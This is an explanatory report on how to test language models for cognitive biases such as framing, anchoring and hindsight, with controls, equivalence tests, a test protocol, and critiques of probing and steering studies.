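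In the robot tasks, GPT-4.1 mini was given instructions such as to put a candle, a candle holder and a plant container on the living-room table. Some versions added a fitting purpose, such as decoration, and others a conflicting one, such as clearing the table. The robot completed 56% of the required steps with neutral instructions, 55% with a fitting purpose and 52% with a conflicting one. It completed the task in every fitting version in 14% of cases, and in every conflicting version in 8.6%.

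These differences are small, and the instructions are not equivalent. One version says that putting the objects on the table is inappropriate if the aim is to clear it, then orders the robot to put them there to clear it. A person given that order would reasonably stop and ask what was wanted.

### Software dilemmas with a shared answer

*Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* describes a simpler test set of software-engineering dilemmas, each with two versions that share the same correct answer. Its developers first wrote 16 pairs by hand, two for each of eight biases: anchoring, availability, confirmation bias, framing, hindsight, overconfidence, the bandwagon effect (following the crowd) and hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards). In each pair, a programmer describes a problem and asks which of two options to choose. The biased version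 adds words that favour the wrong one. In a dilemma about writing tests, for instance, the programmer mentions that a shallow testing strategy has always worked well before.

Three language models then wrote new pairs on the same pattern, about 300 for each bias. To create the answer key, a model translated both versions of each dilemma into programs in the logic language Prolog, using one shared set of rules about good engineering practice. The developers kept a pair only if the two programs reached the same decision in the same number of steps. The model that wrote the dilemma also had to agree with that decision and give the same answer in at least four out of five runs. GPT-4.1 Mini produced 800 usable pairs, while the filters rejected another 2,960 that it wrote.

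Six models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families answered both versions of each pair. The share of pairs with different answers, averaged across models, ranged from 5.9% for anchoring to 35.3% for hindsight. It generally rose with the number of reasoning steps the dilemma required. From the simplest to the most complex dilemmas, it rose 34 percentage points for confirmation bias and 23 for framing, but fell 17 for hindsight and 18 for hyperbolic discounting.

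The results also depended on which model had written the dilemmas. All six models changed more than 11% of their answers in the anchoring pairs written by a DeepSeek model, but almost none in those written by the two GPT models. The 5.9% average for anchoring therefore reflects the mix of models that wrote the dilemmas as much as it reflects the models tested.

### How far a shared answer settles the norm

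When both versions of a question have the same correct answer and only two options, a model that answers them differently has made exactly one mistake, whatever its attitude to risk. The tester doesn't have to argue that a preference is unreasonable, as they would with the disease problem. By the 1 − d/2 limit, a model that changes its answer on 35.3% of the pairs can be right at most about 82% of the time across all the pairs.

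It is harder to establish that the added words should have made no difference. The matching Prolog programs show that the rules do not use those words, but a sensible engineer might use them. For example, a strategy's past success is some evidence that it works, even if good practice recommends another. In the biased version of one handwritten pair, the programmer stresses how quick it is to collect data by hand, although it isn't. A model that accepts this description has relied on false information, which is a different fault from overvaluing the present.

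The hindsight pairs are better in this respect. The biased version reveals that the decision was followed by a failure, but the question begins "Regardless of the outcome", so a model following the prompt should ignore the failure. Changed answers on these pairs are therefore among the hardest to justify, and they were also the most frequent.

Another difficulty is that the prompts omit the rules behind the key. Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026), in *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, tested the effect of including them. Models changed 12.9% of their answers without any special instructions, about 7.6% when the researchers added the relevant rules to both versions, and about 6.3% when the prompt told the model to state the best practices itself and warned it against bias. Some of the original changes probably occurred because the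 model had not settled on the rule that the key assumed. The changes that remained once the standard was explicit are better candidates for bias.

Telling the models to reason step by step instead raised the share of changed answers to 16.1%. Extended reasoning had reduced inconsistency in Faghih and colleagues' experiment, but their paraphrases contained nothing that favoured a wrong answer. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that when a prompt does contain such a cue, reasoning gives the model more opportunity to build an argument on it. They tested only small or inexpensive models and caution that leading reasoning models may behave differently.

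### Confidence, accuracy and anchoring

In a 2026 study of anchoring, Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman found that a model's accuracy does not always predict whether it will resist an anchor. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, a follow-up paper by Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), summarises the study as showing that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Confidence here means how strongly a model favours its current answer over the alternatives.

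Confidence could matter more than accuracy. Suppose a model is choosing between two numbers, and mentioning one of them, the anchor, triples the odds that the model chooses it.

| | Probability of the anchor's number without the anchor | With the anchor | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure of its answer, but wrong | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| Right, but unsure | 45% | 71% | 26 points |

In the first row, neither number is correct. The model has an accuracy of zero and looks almost immune to anchoring. In the second, the model's preferred answer was correct until the anchor appeared. The same push moved the second model's probability almost seven times as far. In general, if p is the probability of the anchor's number, a small push δ to the logarithm of the odds changes it by about

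p(1 − p)δ

This is largest when p is 50% and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. The formula does not include whether the model is right. Real anchors may not push every answer equally hard, so this is only a possible explanation of Owusu and Feldman's result.

The follow-up shows that an anchor can also shift a model's predictions while leaving its final answer correct. Owusu and colleagues gave four small Qwen and Llama models 100 factual questions with nine numerical options each. Before each question, they put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, containing a low or a high number. They recorded the probability of every option as well as the model's top choice. In all four models, low numbers lowered the average estimate and high numbers raised it. The effect was largest in an instruction-tuned Qwen model, whose estimates moved by 14% of the range of options towards the low number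 and by 20% towards the high one.

A small shift is equally ambiguous. The model may have learned to disregard irrelevant numbers, or it may be sure of its answer, correctly or not. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) points out that a model that knows the exact answer may reasonably ignore even an anchor attributed to a reliable source. If a tester compares an old model with a new one on familiar facts, the new one may show less anchoring just because it is surer of those facts. It may still be as easily swayed as the old one on questions that are hard for both.

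Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in bias. The nine models in FramingQA scored within about seven points of each other on the neutral multiple-choice questions, but the gap between their scores with right and wrong hints ranged from 6 to 60 points. To test whether one model is less easily swayed than another, a tester should compare them on questions where they are equally confident without the trigger. For multiple-choice questions, the tester can measure that confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to the options. If the company does not disclose them, the tester can ask the control question many times and use the share of replies that agree.

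## Controls that separate a bias from an artefact of the prompt

If a model's answers differ between the control and the treatment, something in the treatment changed them. The cause may be the suspected trigger, but prompts that differ in a trigger usually differ in other ways too. The treatment may list the options in another order, change an incidental phrase, add real information, or just contain more text. A tester can vary each of these separately and see whether the answers change with it.

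### Order and labels

In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 three words from a category such as countries, labelled A, B and C, and asked whether B or C was closer to A. They drew the words at random, so an unbiased judge would choose each position and each letter about half the time. Across about 64,000 answers, GPT-4 chose the first option 64.29% of the time and the option labelled B 66.72% of the time.

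Brucks and Toubia could measure the two preferences separately because option B came first in only half of the prompts. Let x be the share of answers that chose the first option when it was labelled B, and y the share when it was labelled C. Then

(x + y)/2 = 0.643 and (x + 1 − y)/2 = 0.667

which gives x ≈ 0.81 and y ≈ 0.48. GPT-4 strongly preferred the first option when it was called B and had almost no preference when it was called C. A tester who always put B first would have seen 81% and could not have said whether the position or the letter was responsible.

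Replacing the letters with symbols doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, with sets of five items, Brucks and Toubia used symbols such as % and * as labels in half of the prompts. GPT-4's preference between labels shrank, but the model chose the first option 73% of the time, compared with 54% when the labels were letters. Meta's Llama 3.1 preferred % to * as strongly as B to C.

A model's preference for a position or label can create a false framing effect if the safe option comes first in one version and second in the other. It can also hide a real effect, because a model that picks the first option 95% of the time under both wordings has little room to shift. The remedy is to present every scenario in both orders and with both labellings, in the control as well as the treatment, and average the results.

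Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random did not stop it favouring the first option. It picked that option between 63.8% and 65.0% of the time whether the prompt described the order and labels as random, described them as chosen, or gave no explanation. Llama 3.1 began to favour the second option when given either explanation.

Brucks and Toubia report that taking the majority answer over all 32 versions of a question removed the lean, with the set they had numbered 2 winning 50.01% of the time. But the design practically guarantees this figure, however badly the model judges similarity. Swapping sets 2 and 3 produces the same 32 prompts, so the majority answer cannot depend on how the sets are numbered. Their better evidence is a separate check against a rough computer measure of word similarity, in which combining prompts also made GPT-4's answers more accurate.

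### Incidental wording

A framing test compares "saved" with "die", but each prompt also contains dozens of other words that the tester could have chosen differently. To find out how much those matter, the tester can write several paraphrases of each version and compare the gap between the frames with the spread within them. Here are some invented results, as the percentage of answers that chose the safe option:

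| | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 82 | 90 | 86 | 86 | 8 |
| Loss wording | 60 | 74 | 67 | 67 | 14 |

The 19-point gap between the averages is larger than the spread within either set of wordings, and every gain wording produced more safe choices than any loss wording. With only one wording of each kind, the tester could have found a gap as small as 8 points (82 − 74) or as large as 30 (90 − 60). Sending those two prompts a thousand times each would measure that gap very precisely, but would not show that other wordings give a different result.

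The 19-point gap is still uncertain because six wordings are a small sample. If they are six unrelated phrasings, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 33 points. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by making each incidental change in both frames, so that paraphrase 1 of the loss wording differs from paraphrase 1 of the gain wording only in the frame. The three matched gaps are then 22, 16 and 19 points. They vary much less than the raw percentages, so the interval narrows to about 12 to 26 points.

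Paraphrases must not change the feature under test. Changing "programme" to "plan" is fine, but changing "die" to "are lost" may weaken the frame. The tester should also have someone check that the facts are the same. Mirrored scenarios, like those of Chandramouli and Gernand, control for topic as paraphrases control for wording.

Repeating a prompt can add very little information, and *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an extreme case. Five models answered a pricing question 20 times with each of two anchors. Two models showed some anchoring. The other three never varied their answers, so their later runs added nothing to the first.

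*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes what can happen when researchers don't check the effect of wording. Researchers had reported that GPT models had human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving more lives. Others then found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of these preferences.

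### Information in the cue

A shift that remains after these controls may still be a reasonable response to the trigger, because the trigger can contain information about the answer. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested three OpenAI models on questions that came with a high or a low number as a hint. In 151 of 162 comparisons, the answers moved in the direction of the hint. People usually give hints to be helpful, so following one is not obviously a mistake.

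To separate anchoring bias from a reasonable use of evidence, a test can keep the number in the prompt the same and change how reliable its source is. An-Sheng Jhang did this with recent models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026). The models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a number that was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Some prompts attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed it to a reliable reference source. A model's answers should shift equally in both cases if it is drawn to any number it sees, but only for the reliable source if it weighs the number as evidence.

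Jhang measured the movement with an anchoring index:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and 1 means that the estimates were as far apart, proportionally, as the anchors. If the correct answer is 600, the anchors are 900 and 400, and a model that answers 630 and 570 has an index of 0.12. By this formula, the median estimates of 45 and 25 in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment give an index of 0.31, although their anchors, 65 and 10, were much further apart.

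The average indices were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Number from a random generator | Same number from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 |
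| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −0.37 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed their answers when shown random numbers, but changed them a lot when the same numbers seemed trustworthy. The second result shows that a number could influence these models on these questions. Without it, a tester could not tell whether the models had disregarded the numbers because they were random or were too confident in their answers for any number to change them.

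Certainty probably explains why Gemini 3.8 Flash with high reasoning ignored both sources. In a pilot, it already knew the answer in 80% of its estimates without an anchor. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) linked confidence to resistance to anchoring. It also found that high anchors have more effect than low ones, which is a reason to test both, along with a version that has no anchor.

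The intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are too wide to support any conclusion.

These results look very different from those of an earlier study, *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which supplied 30 of the 50 questions. It put the human index at 0.4 to 0.6 and reported that most of the models it tested were at least as anchored as people. Newer models may be better at disregarding numbers, but the mention of a random generator may also have helped them. Users rarely say that a number is meaningless, so a tester should add a version that gives the number without a source.

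Yiderigun Borjigin and colleagues published the benchmark AnchorBench in 2026. According to Jhang, it separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them into prompts in several ways. A thorough test would vary a number's plausibility independently of its source, for example by attributing a sensible figure to a random generator and an absurd one to a trusted handbook.

### Random labels and informed advice

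The same method works for status-quo bias. If a prompt describes one insurance policy as the customer's current one, a model may reasonably infer that the customer chose it for a reason. Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions with two options each and asked how likely a given option was to be better for the person. In some prompts, one option was the current arrangement, but only because it had been assigned by chance. In others, an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended one of the options.

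The random label moved the average answer by less than two percentage points in every model, while advice moved it by 50 to 66 points in the five setups with figures available here.

 The models were therefore able to take a hint about which option was better, and they gave a random label almost no weight.

Earlier results on status-quo bias conflict. Malberg and colleagues found that models leaned away from the current option, while John Horton and colleagues found a preference for it. Jhang points out that earlier prompts often mixed a status-quo label with a preselected default or an implied endorsement, which could explain the disagreement.

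Telling the model that a coin toss decided the label or the order of the options also helps to show why its answers shift. If the shift disappears, the model had probably been drawing a conclusion from that feature. If the shift persists, as GPT-4's preference for the first option did, the model is probably reacting to the feature itself.

### Questions that are too easy

Jhang also tested base-rate neglect, with problems that gave the frequency of a condition and the accuracy of a test for it. Each model's single answers were off by at most 0.02 percentage points on average, even those of the small Qwen3-8B. This shows that the models can apply Bayes' rule to clearly stated numbers, but it leaves no errors to study.

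Qwen3-8B did worse on a harder version, in which the numbers appeared in eight short stories. Its single estimates on a scale from 0 to 100 were off by 37 points on average. The answer format had also changed, so the stories may not be the only cause. A tester who used only the first set would have concluded that the model had no problem with base rates.

After a pilot, Jhang kept 45 formal tests. Eleven confirmed a shift, seven on hindsight and four on the conjunction fallacy. None of the three tests on anchoring or the 12 on status-quo labels and defaults confirmed a shift. Many of the 45 compared two ways of asking for an answer, rather than prompts with and without a trigger, so 11 out of 45 is not a rate of bias.

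### Added text

A treatment prompt is often longer than its control, and the extra text may contain more than the trigger. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by adding an intermediate prompt. Companies use models as judges to grade drafts and send weak ones back for revision. In the study, eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The control prompt contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. The intermediate prompt added a note that the text was a revision. The full prompt also added an attempt number and a previous score, which was really a random number below the pass mark of 4.

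The full prompt lowered the average grade for all eight models compared with the plain prompt, and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero for seven of them. The drop was 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers collected 185,271 valid grades but based the intervals on variation between the 20 texts.

In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average grade was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with the full version, which also included the previous score. The note alone therefore accounted for 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop. Without the note-only prompt, a tester might attribute the whole drop to the previous score. The other 0.44 could come from the score, the attempt number or the changed layout. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a matching template with an irrelevant number.

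The revision note made little difference in another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 commercial messages that an older program had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the mistakes with no note, 23.0% with the revision note, and 11.3% when the prompt also included the old, wrong label.

Changing the size of the anchor is a further check, because an anchor should pull grades towards itself. On the creative-writing task, it made almost no difference whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to being told that an earlier judge had rejected the text, which is closer to deferring to another judge than to anchoring. On a summarisation task, the grade did rise with the previous score, by 0.27 for each point. A warning to disregard the earlier score removed this relationship, which on its own would suggest that the warning worked, but grades still dropped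 by 0.46 points overall, compared with 0.43 without the warning.

### When the prompt gives the answer

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language mistakes in 123 short passages. Some prompts stated that the text had "exactly" two more or two fewer errors than it really had. The four GPT and Claude models reported 3.28 to 3.74 more errors with the higher number than with the lower one, almost the full difference of four. The counts from the two Gemini models changed by only 0.14 to 0.21, but these models reported too few errors under every prompt, so the small change is not clear evidence that they resist the prompt's framing.

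GPT-4o was tested on one passage that contained four mistakes. It found one real mistake when the prompt did not give a number. When told there were six, it reported the same mistake and five false ones, including spaces that did not exist.

This looks like anchoring, but the prompt stated the number as a fact and told the models to find that many errors. Yang notes that the design cannot separate anchoring from following instructions. Attributing the number to a random generator, as in the factual questions above, would help separate the two.

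The experiment also shows how a cue can inflate an accuracy score. On 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised a score for reporting the right number by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised a score for making the right corrections by only 0.04. The cue mostly gave the models the number of errors to report and did little to help them locate those errors.

### How much to tell the model

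Lin notes that if a prompt doesn't specify the task, a model may calculate which gamble pays more on average when the researcher wanted to measure its attitude to risk. A tester can explain the task more fully to try to prevent this, but Lin also notes that if the prompt specifies too much, the test measures how well the model follows instructions.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change how much hindsight bias a model shows. In Jhang's experiment, models read a situation and estimated how likely an outcome was. In other conversations, they were told that the outcome had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand. GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were 46 points higher when it knew the outcome than when it didn't. When the prompt also told it to set the outcome aside, its estimates were 2 points lower than when it didn't know.

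GPT-6.1 Sol's apparently very large hindsight bias in the second result may have arisen because it understood the question as asking about an event that it now knew had happened, for which the right answer is 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3 points lower with the instruction and 1 point higher without it, so the two models differ mainly in how they handle the open question.

A tester should run both an open prompt, which leaves the goal unstated, and a specified prompt, and report the results separately, because neither version is the correct one. The open prompt shows what users will get if they don't explain what they want, and the specified prompt shows whether the model can meet the standard once it is given. The specified prompt should state the goal, such as saving as many people as possible on average, without warning the model about the bias or telling it which words to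 ignore.

### Why a missing shift does not prove invariance

A result that is not statistically significant may mean that there is no shift, or that the test was too small to detect one. To claim that a trigger makes no practical difference, the tester needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the tester chooses a margin, the smallest shift that would matter. The data must then rule out shifts of that size or larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift must lie within the margin.

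Jhang set a margin of 0.10 for the anchoring index but ran no equivalence test, and warns that a non-significant result does not establish equivalence. The published 95% intervals, which are stricter than the 90% intervals that such a test needs, show how the conclusions can differ:

| Model | Random-anchor index | Is there a shift? | Is it within 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.07 to 0.10 | Not detected | Yes, narrowly |
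| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.01 to 0.07 | Yes, but a small one | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.94 to 0.98 | Not detected | Unknown |

A conventional test would find no significant anchoring in either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b. But the data for gpt-oss-120b are compatible both with ignoring the anchors and with following them almost completely. Gemini's shift is detectable but too small to matter by this standard.

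Showing equivalence takes more data than people often expect. Suppose a tester sets a margin of 5 points and has three matched pairs of paraphrases whose gaps vary as much as those in the invented example. The 90% interval would extend 5.1 points on either side of the average gap, so even an observed average of exactly zero would fail the test. With six pairs, the interval would extend about 2.5 points on either side.

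### A test protocol

The following steps suit a framing test with two options, and a tester can adapt them to other biases.

1. Before running anything, write down the trigger, the norm, the expected direction of the shift and the smallest shift that would matter to someone who uses the model.

2. Write about 20 scenarios on different topics, and use every topic under both frames. Describe both sides of both options, and include any fact that the wording might otherwise hint at, such as the usual survival rate.

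3. Write four matched pairs of paraphrases for each scenario. Ask someone who does not know the hypothesis to check that the facts are the same in each pair.

4. Present each prompt in both option orders and with both labellings. Twenty scenarios, two frames, four paraphrases and four layouts make 640 prompts. Three runs of each take 1,920 calls, which are much more informative than 960 runs of a single pair.

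5. Add comparison prompts. Send some controls a second time unchanged to measure random variation, and add irrelevant text of the same length to others. Also include a version with a good reason to change the answer, such as informed advice, to confirm that the test can detect a shift. If the trigger is a number or a label, attribute it to chance in one version, to a reliable source in another, and to nobody in a third.

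6. Repeat the test with a prompt that states the goal, and keep those results separate.

7. Use a new conversation for every call and the settings that users will have. Shuffle the calls, so that an unannounced update to the model affects control and treatment alike, and record refusals as a separate answer.

8. Average the runs for each prompt, then the prompts for each scenario, and calculate the confidence interval from the differences between scenarios. Report the share of changed answers next to the shift, and the accuracy if the questions have a key.

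9. Compare the interval with the margin from step 1. If it lies entirely beyond the margin, the shift is large enough to matter, and the comparison prompts can help to identify its cause. If it lies entirely within the margin, the trigger makes no practical difference on questions like these. If it crosses the margin, the result is inconclusive, and the next step is to write more scenarios.

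## Evidence from training and from inside the model

Paired prompts can show that a model's answer changes, but not why. The change may reflect a stable property of the model or a reaction to particular words. To tell these apart, researchers have compared models at different stages of training and examined the calculations inside them.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it on sample requests paired with good answers (instruction tuning), and often train it further to produce replies that people prefer.

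### Biases before and after tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on three biases. One was the certainty effect, people's disproportionate preference for sure outcomes. In the control example, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment multiplies both probabilities by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. Expected utility theory allows either choice but requires the same one both times, because multiplying both probabilities by the same number doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. People tend to switch to the certain $3,000.

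The bias score is the shift towards the option that becomes certain, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Model family | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Further trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | not tested |

The increase for T5 was not statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones.

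But a pretrained model that scores near zero may still have a bias. On another task, pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, regardless of its content, so its answers could show little human-like bias. Pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included unrelated sample questions to demonstrate the format. The tuned version scored about the same without samples, so the tendency probably existed before tuning.

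Another of the three tests, on belief bias, asked whether a conclusion follows logically from two statements. The score was the model's accuracy when common knowledge pointed to the right answer, minus its accuracy on arguments about invented things such as "zint" and "thade". Among the GPT-3 versions, the more accurate ones had higher bias scores. This is not very surprising, because a model that guesses gets no help from common knowledge and so scores near zero.

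### Swapping the training data

A year later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction data and on the other's. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which affect the order of the examples and some starting values. They scored the 12 tuned models on 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' test pairs.

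Changing only the random seed shifted the bias scores, slightly more than it shifted scores on a knowledge benchmark. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own tuned versions of OLMo and T5. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but these account for only 24% and 35% of the variation in scores. The researchers had used a tuning method that needs less computation and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may explain some of the difference from the developers' versions.

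To compare the effects of pretraining and tuning, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. The silhouette score of a model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from models in its own group and b its average distance from the other group. An average near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and an average near 0 means that the groups overlap.

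| How the models were grouped | Average silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining affected the models' biases more than instruction data did, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned. However, models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, which is weak support for the conclusion that biases come primarily from pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of their pretraining text. Because Malberg and colleagues' score depends on where the control answer starts, two models might have similar scores just because they tend to pick similar points on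 a scale.

### The format can hide a bias

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a problem with comparing pretrained and tuned models in the same chat format. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." In chat format, four of the six pretrained models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Tuning therefore seemed to make four models more likely to follow cues.

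When both versions read plain text instead, the pretrained models often followed cues, and tuning significantly reduced this in four of the six models. Tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, made it follow cues in chat format as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. The short tuning probably taught it to use the format, which revealed its existing tendency to follow cues.

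Later training can still strengthen the tendency. The final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, increased the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. These experiments tested wrong hints, so they do not establish where the certainty effect comes from, but they are a good reason to distrust a low bias score from a model that cannot handle the question format.

### What CogBias measured

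*CogBias*, from April 2026, combines bias tests with an examination of what happens inside the models. Its developers define a bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from a correct answer that can be computed. They took questions from four existing test sets, one for each family of biases, and gave them to three models:

| Family | Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
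| Judgement | Average shift on a scale from 0 to 100 | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing | Choices between two replies that depended on their order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Social | Correct use of "cannot be determined" where a stereotype suggests an answer | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | First option chosen in opinion questions (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

Only the social measure compares answers with an answer key. The judgement tests come from Malberg and colleagues, and most have no correct answer that anyone could compute. In one, a marketing manager estimates how likely a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed, and the treatment version adds the relevant fact that a competitor's similar line led to a 25% increase in market share. The developers treat the model's own control answer as correct, so they count a shift away from it as an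 error.

This also undermines their finding that debiasing instructions backfire on judgement questions. Telling the models to think carefully and use only objective facts lowered agreement with the control answer by 4.4 points. They count this as a loss of accuracy, but agreement would also fall if the instruction led a model to a better estimate.

The instruction for opinion questions appeared to work much better, raising a score for position independence by 40.5 points. The score is 100 if a model picks the first option half the time and zero if it always or never does. But in the printed example, the developers also shuffled the options, which can raise the score by itself. A model that always answers that living standards will "get better", the first of three options, scores zero. After shuffling, it picks the first option a third of the time and scores 67, even though its answer is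 the same.

### What the probes detected

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to predict some property of the prompt. The developers of *CogBias* trained probes on Llama and Qwen, whose internals are open to inspection, in three steps:

1. They ran between 214 and 3,000 pairs of prompts per family through each model and recorded the activations at the last token in all 80 layers.
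2. They labelled each set of activations "biased" or "control", depending on the prompt. A standard statistical method then assigned a weight to each number, so that the weighted sum was high for biased prompts and low for control prompts.
3. They tested the weights on the fifth of the pairs that they had held back. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The first probes were more than 99% accurate, but only because they had learned to detect a debiasing instruction that was missing from the other prompts and present in the controls. The developers then added a paragraph of advice to both versions. For judgement questions, the advice in one version was that similar past cases "often provide reliable indicators" of future performance, and in the other that they "do not reliably predict" it. The new probes were 97.8% accurate on average, ranging from 93.9% for social biases to 99.8% for judgement.

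The developers gave both versions advice in the same format and matched the number of tokens, so neither the presence of an instruction nor length can explain the result. Statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation. But the probes could still be detecting which advice the prompt contains. The labels depend only on the prompt, so a probe could be perfectly accurate even if the model gave the same answer to both versions.

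The prompts for information processing make this explanation more plausible. The version meant to encourage the bias says that vivid events "often feel more frequent or likely than they actually are", which also warns against the bias. The probes still distinguished the two versions 98.2% of the time.

The developers treat near-perfect accuracy in the earliest layers as a sign that a probe has picked up on surface wording. The new judgement probes for Llama averaged 99.82% across all 80 layers, so accuracy in the first layer must have been at least about 86%. A better test would apply the probes to ordinary prompts without advice and check whether they predict which answers will shift.

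### What steering changed

Steering changes the activations to see whether the answers change too. The developers averaged the activations for the biased prompts, subtracted the average for the control prompts, and scaled the difference to a length of one. This gave them a direction, v. As the model wrote its reply, they subtracted a multiple of v from the activations h in one layer:

h′ = h − αv

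The number α sets the strength. At the best settings, the share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%. According to the abstract, Llama's other abilities hardly suffered, while Qwen's fell by up to 19.0 points. But the tests of other abilities mostly used much weaker steering than the headline results did:

| Model and family | Strength for the headline result | Strength in the ability tests | Bias reduction in the ability tests | Average change on 25 benchmarks |
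|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgement | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6.2% | +0.1 points |
| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 4.7% | +0.3 |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 8.7% | −0.9 |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 0.0 |
| Qwen, judgement | 3.0 | 2.2 | 13.5% | −19.0 |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 12.8% | −10.8 |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14.3% | −0.3 |
| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15.1% | −1.1 |

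Llama kept its abilities when steering reduced bias by 5% to 9%, but the table does not show whether it kept them at the settings behind the headline results. Qwen's score fell by 19 points when steering reduced its bias by less than 14%.

A more serious problem is that random directions worked about as well as learned ones. At a strength of 1.5, learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 on average and random ones by 0.113. None of the eight comparisons was statistically significant, and random directions did better in three. The developers acknowledge that these results are consistent with a general disturbance of the model, but they still call the advantage of the learned directions systematic, which contradicts their own figures.

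Disturbing a model can lower its judgement bias score without improving its judgement, because a model that gives the same answer to everything counts as unbiased. Very strong steering brought the bias score to zero in every family and both models. In an early trial, steering at a strength of 1.0 also left the models unable to answer simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, although the developers later found settings that did less damage.

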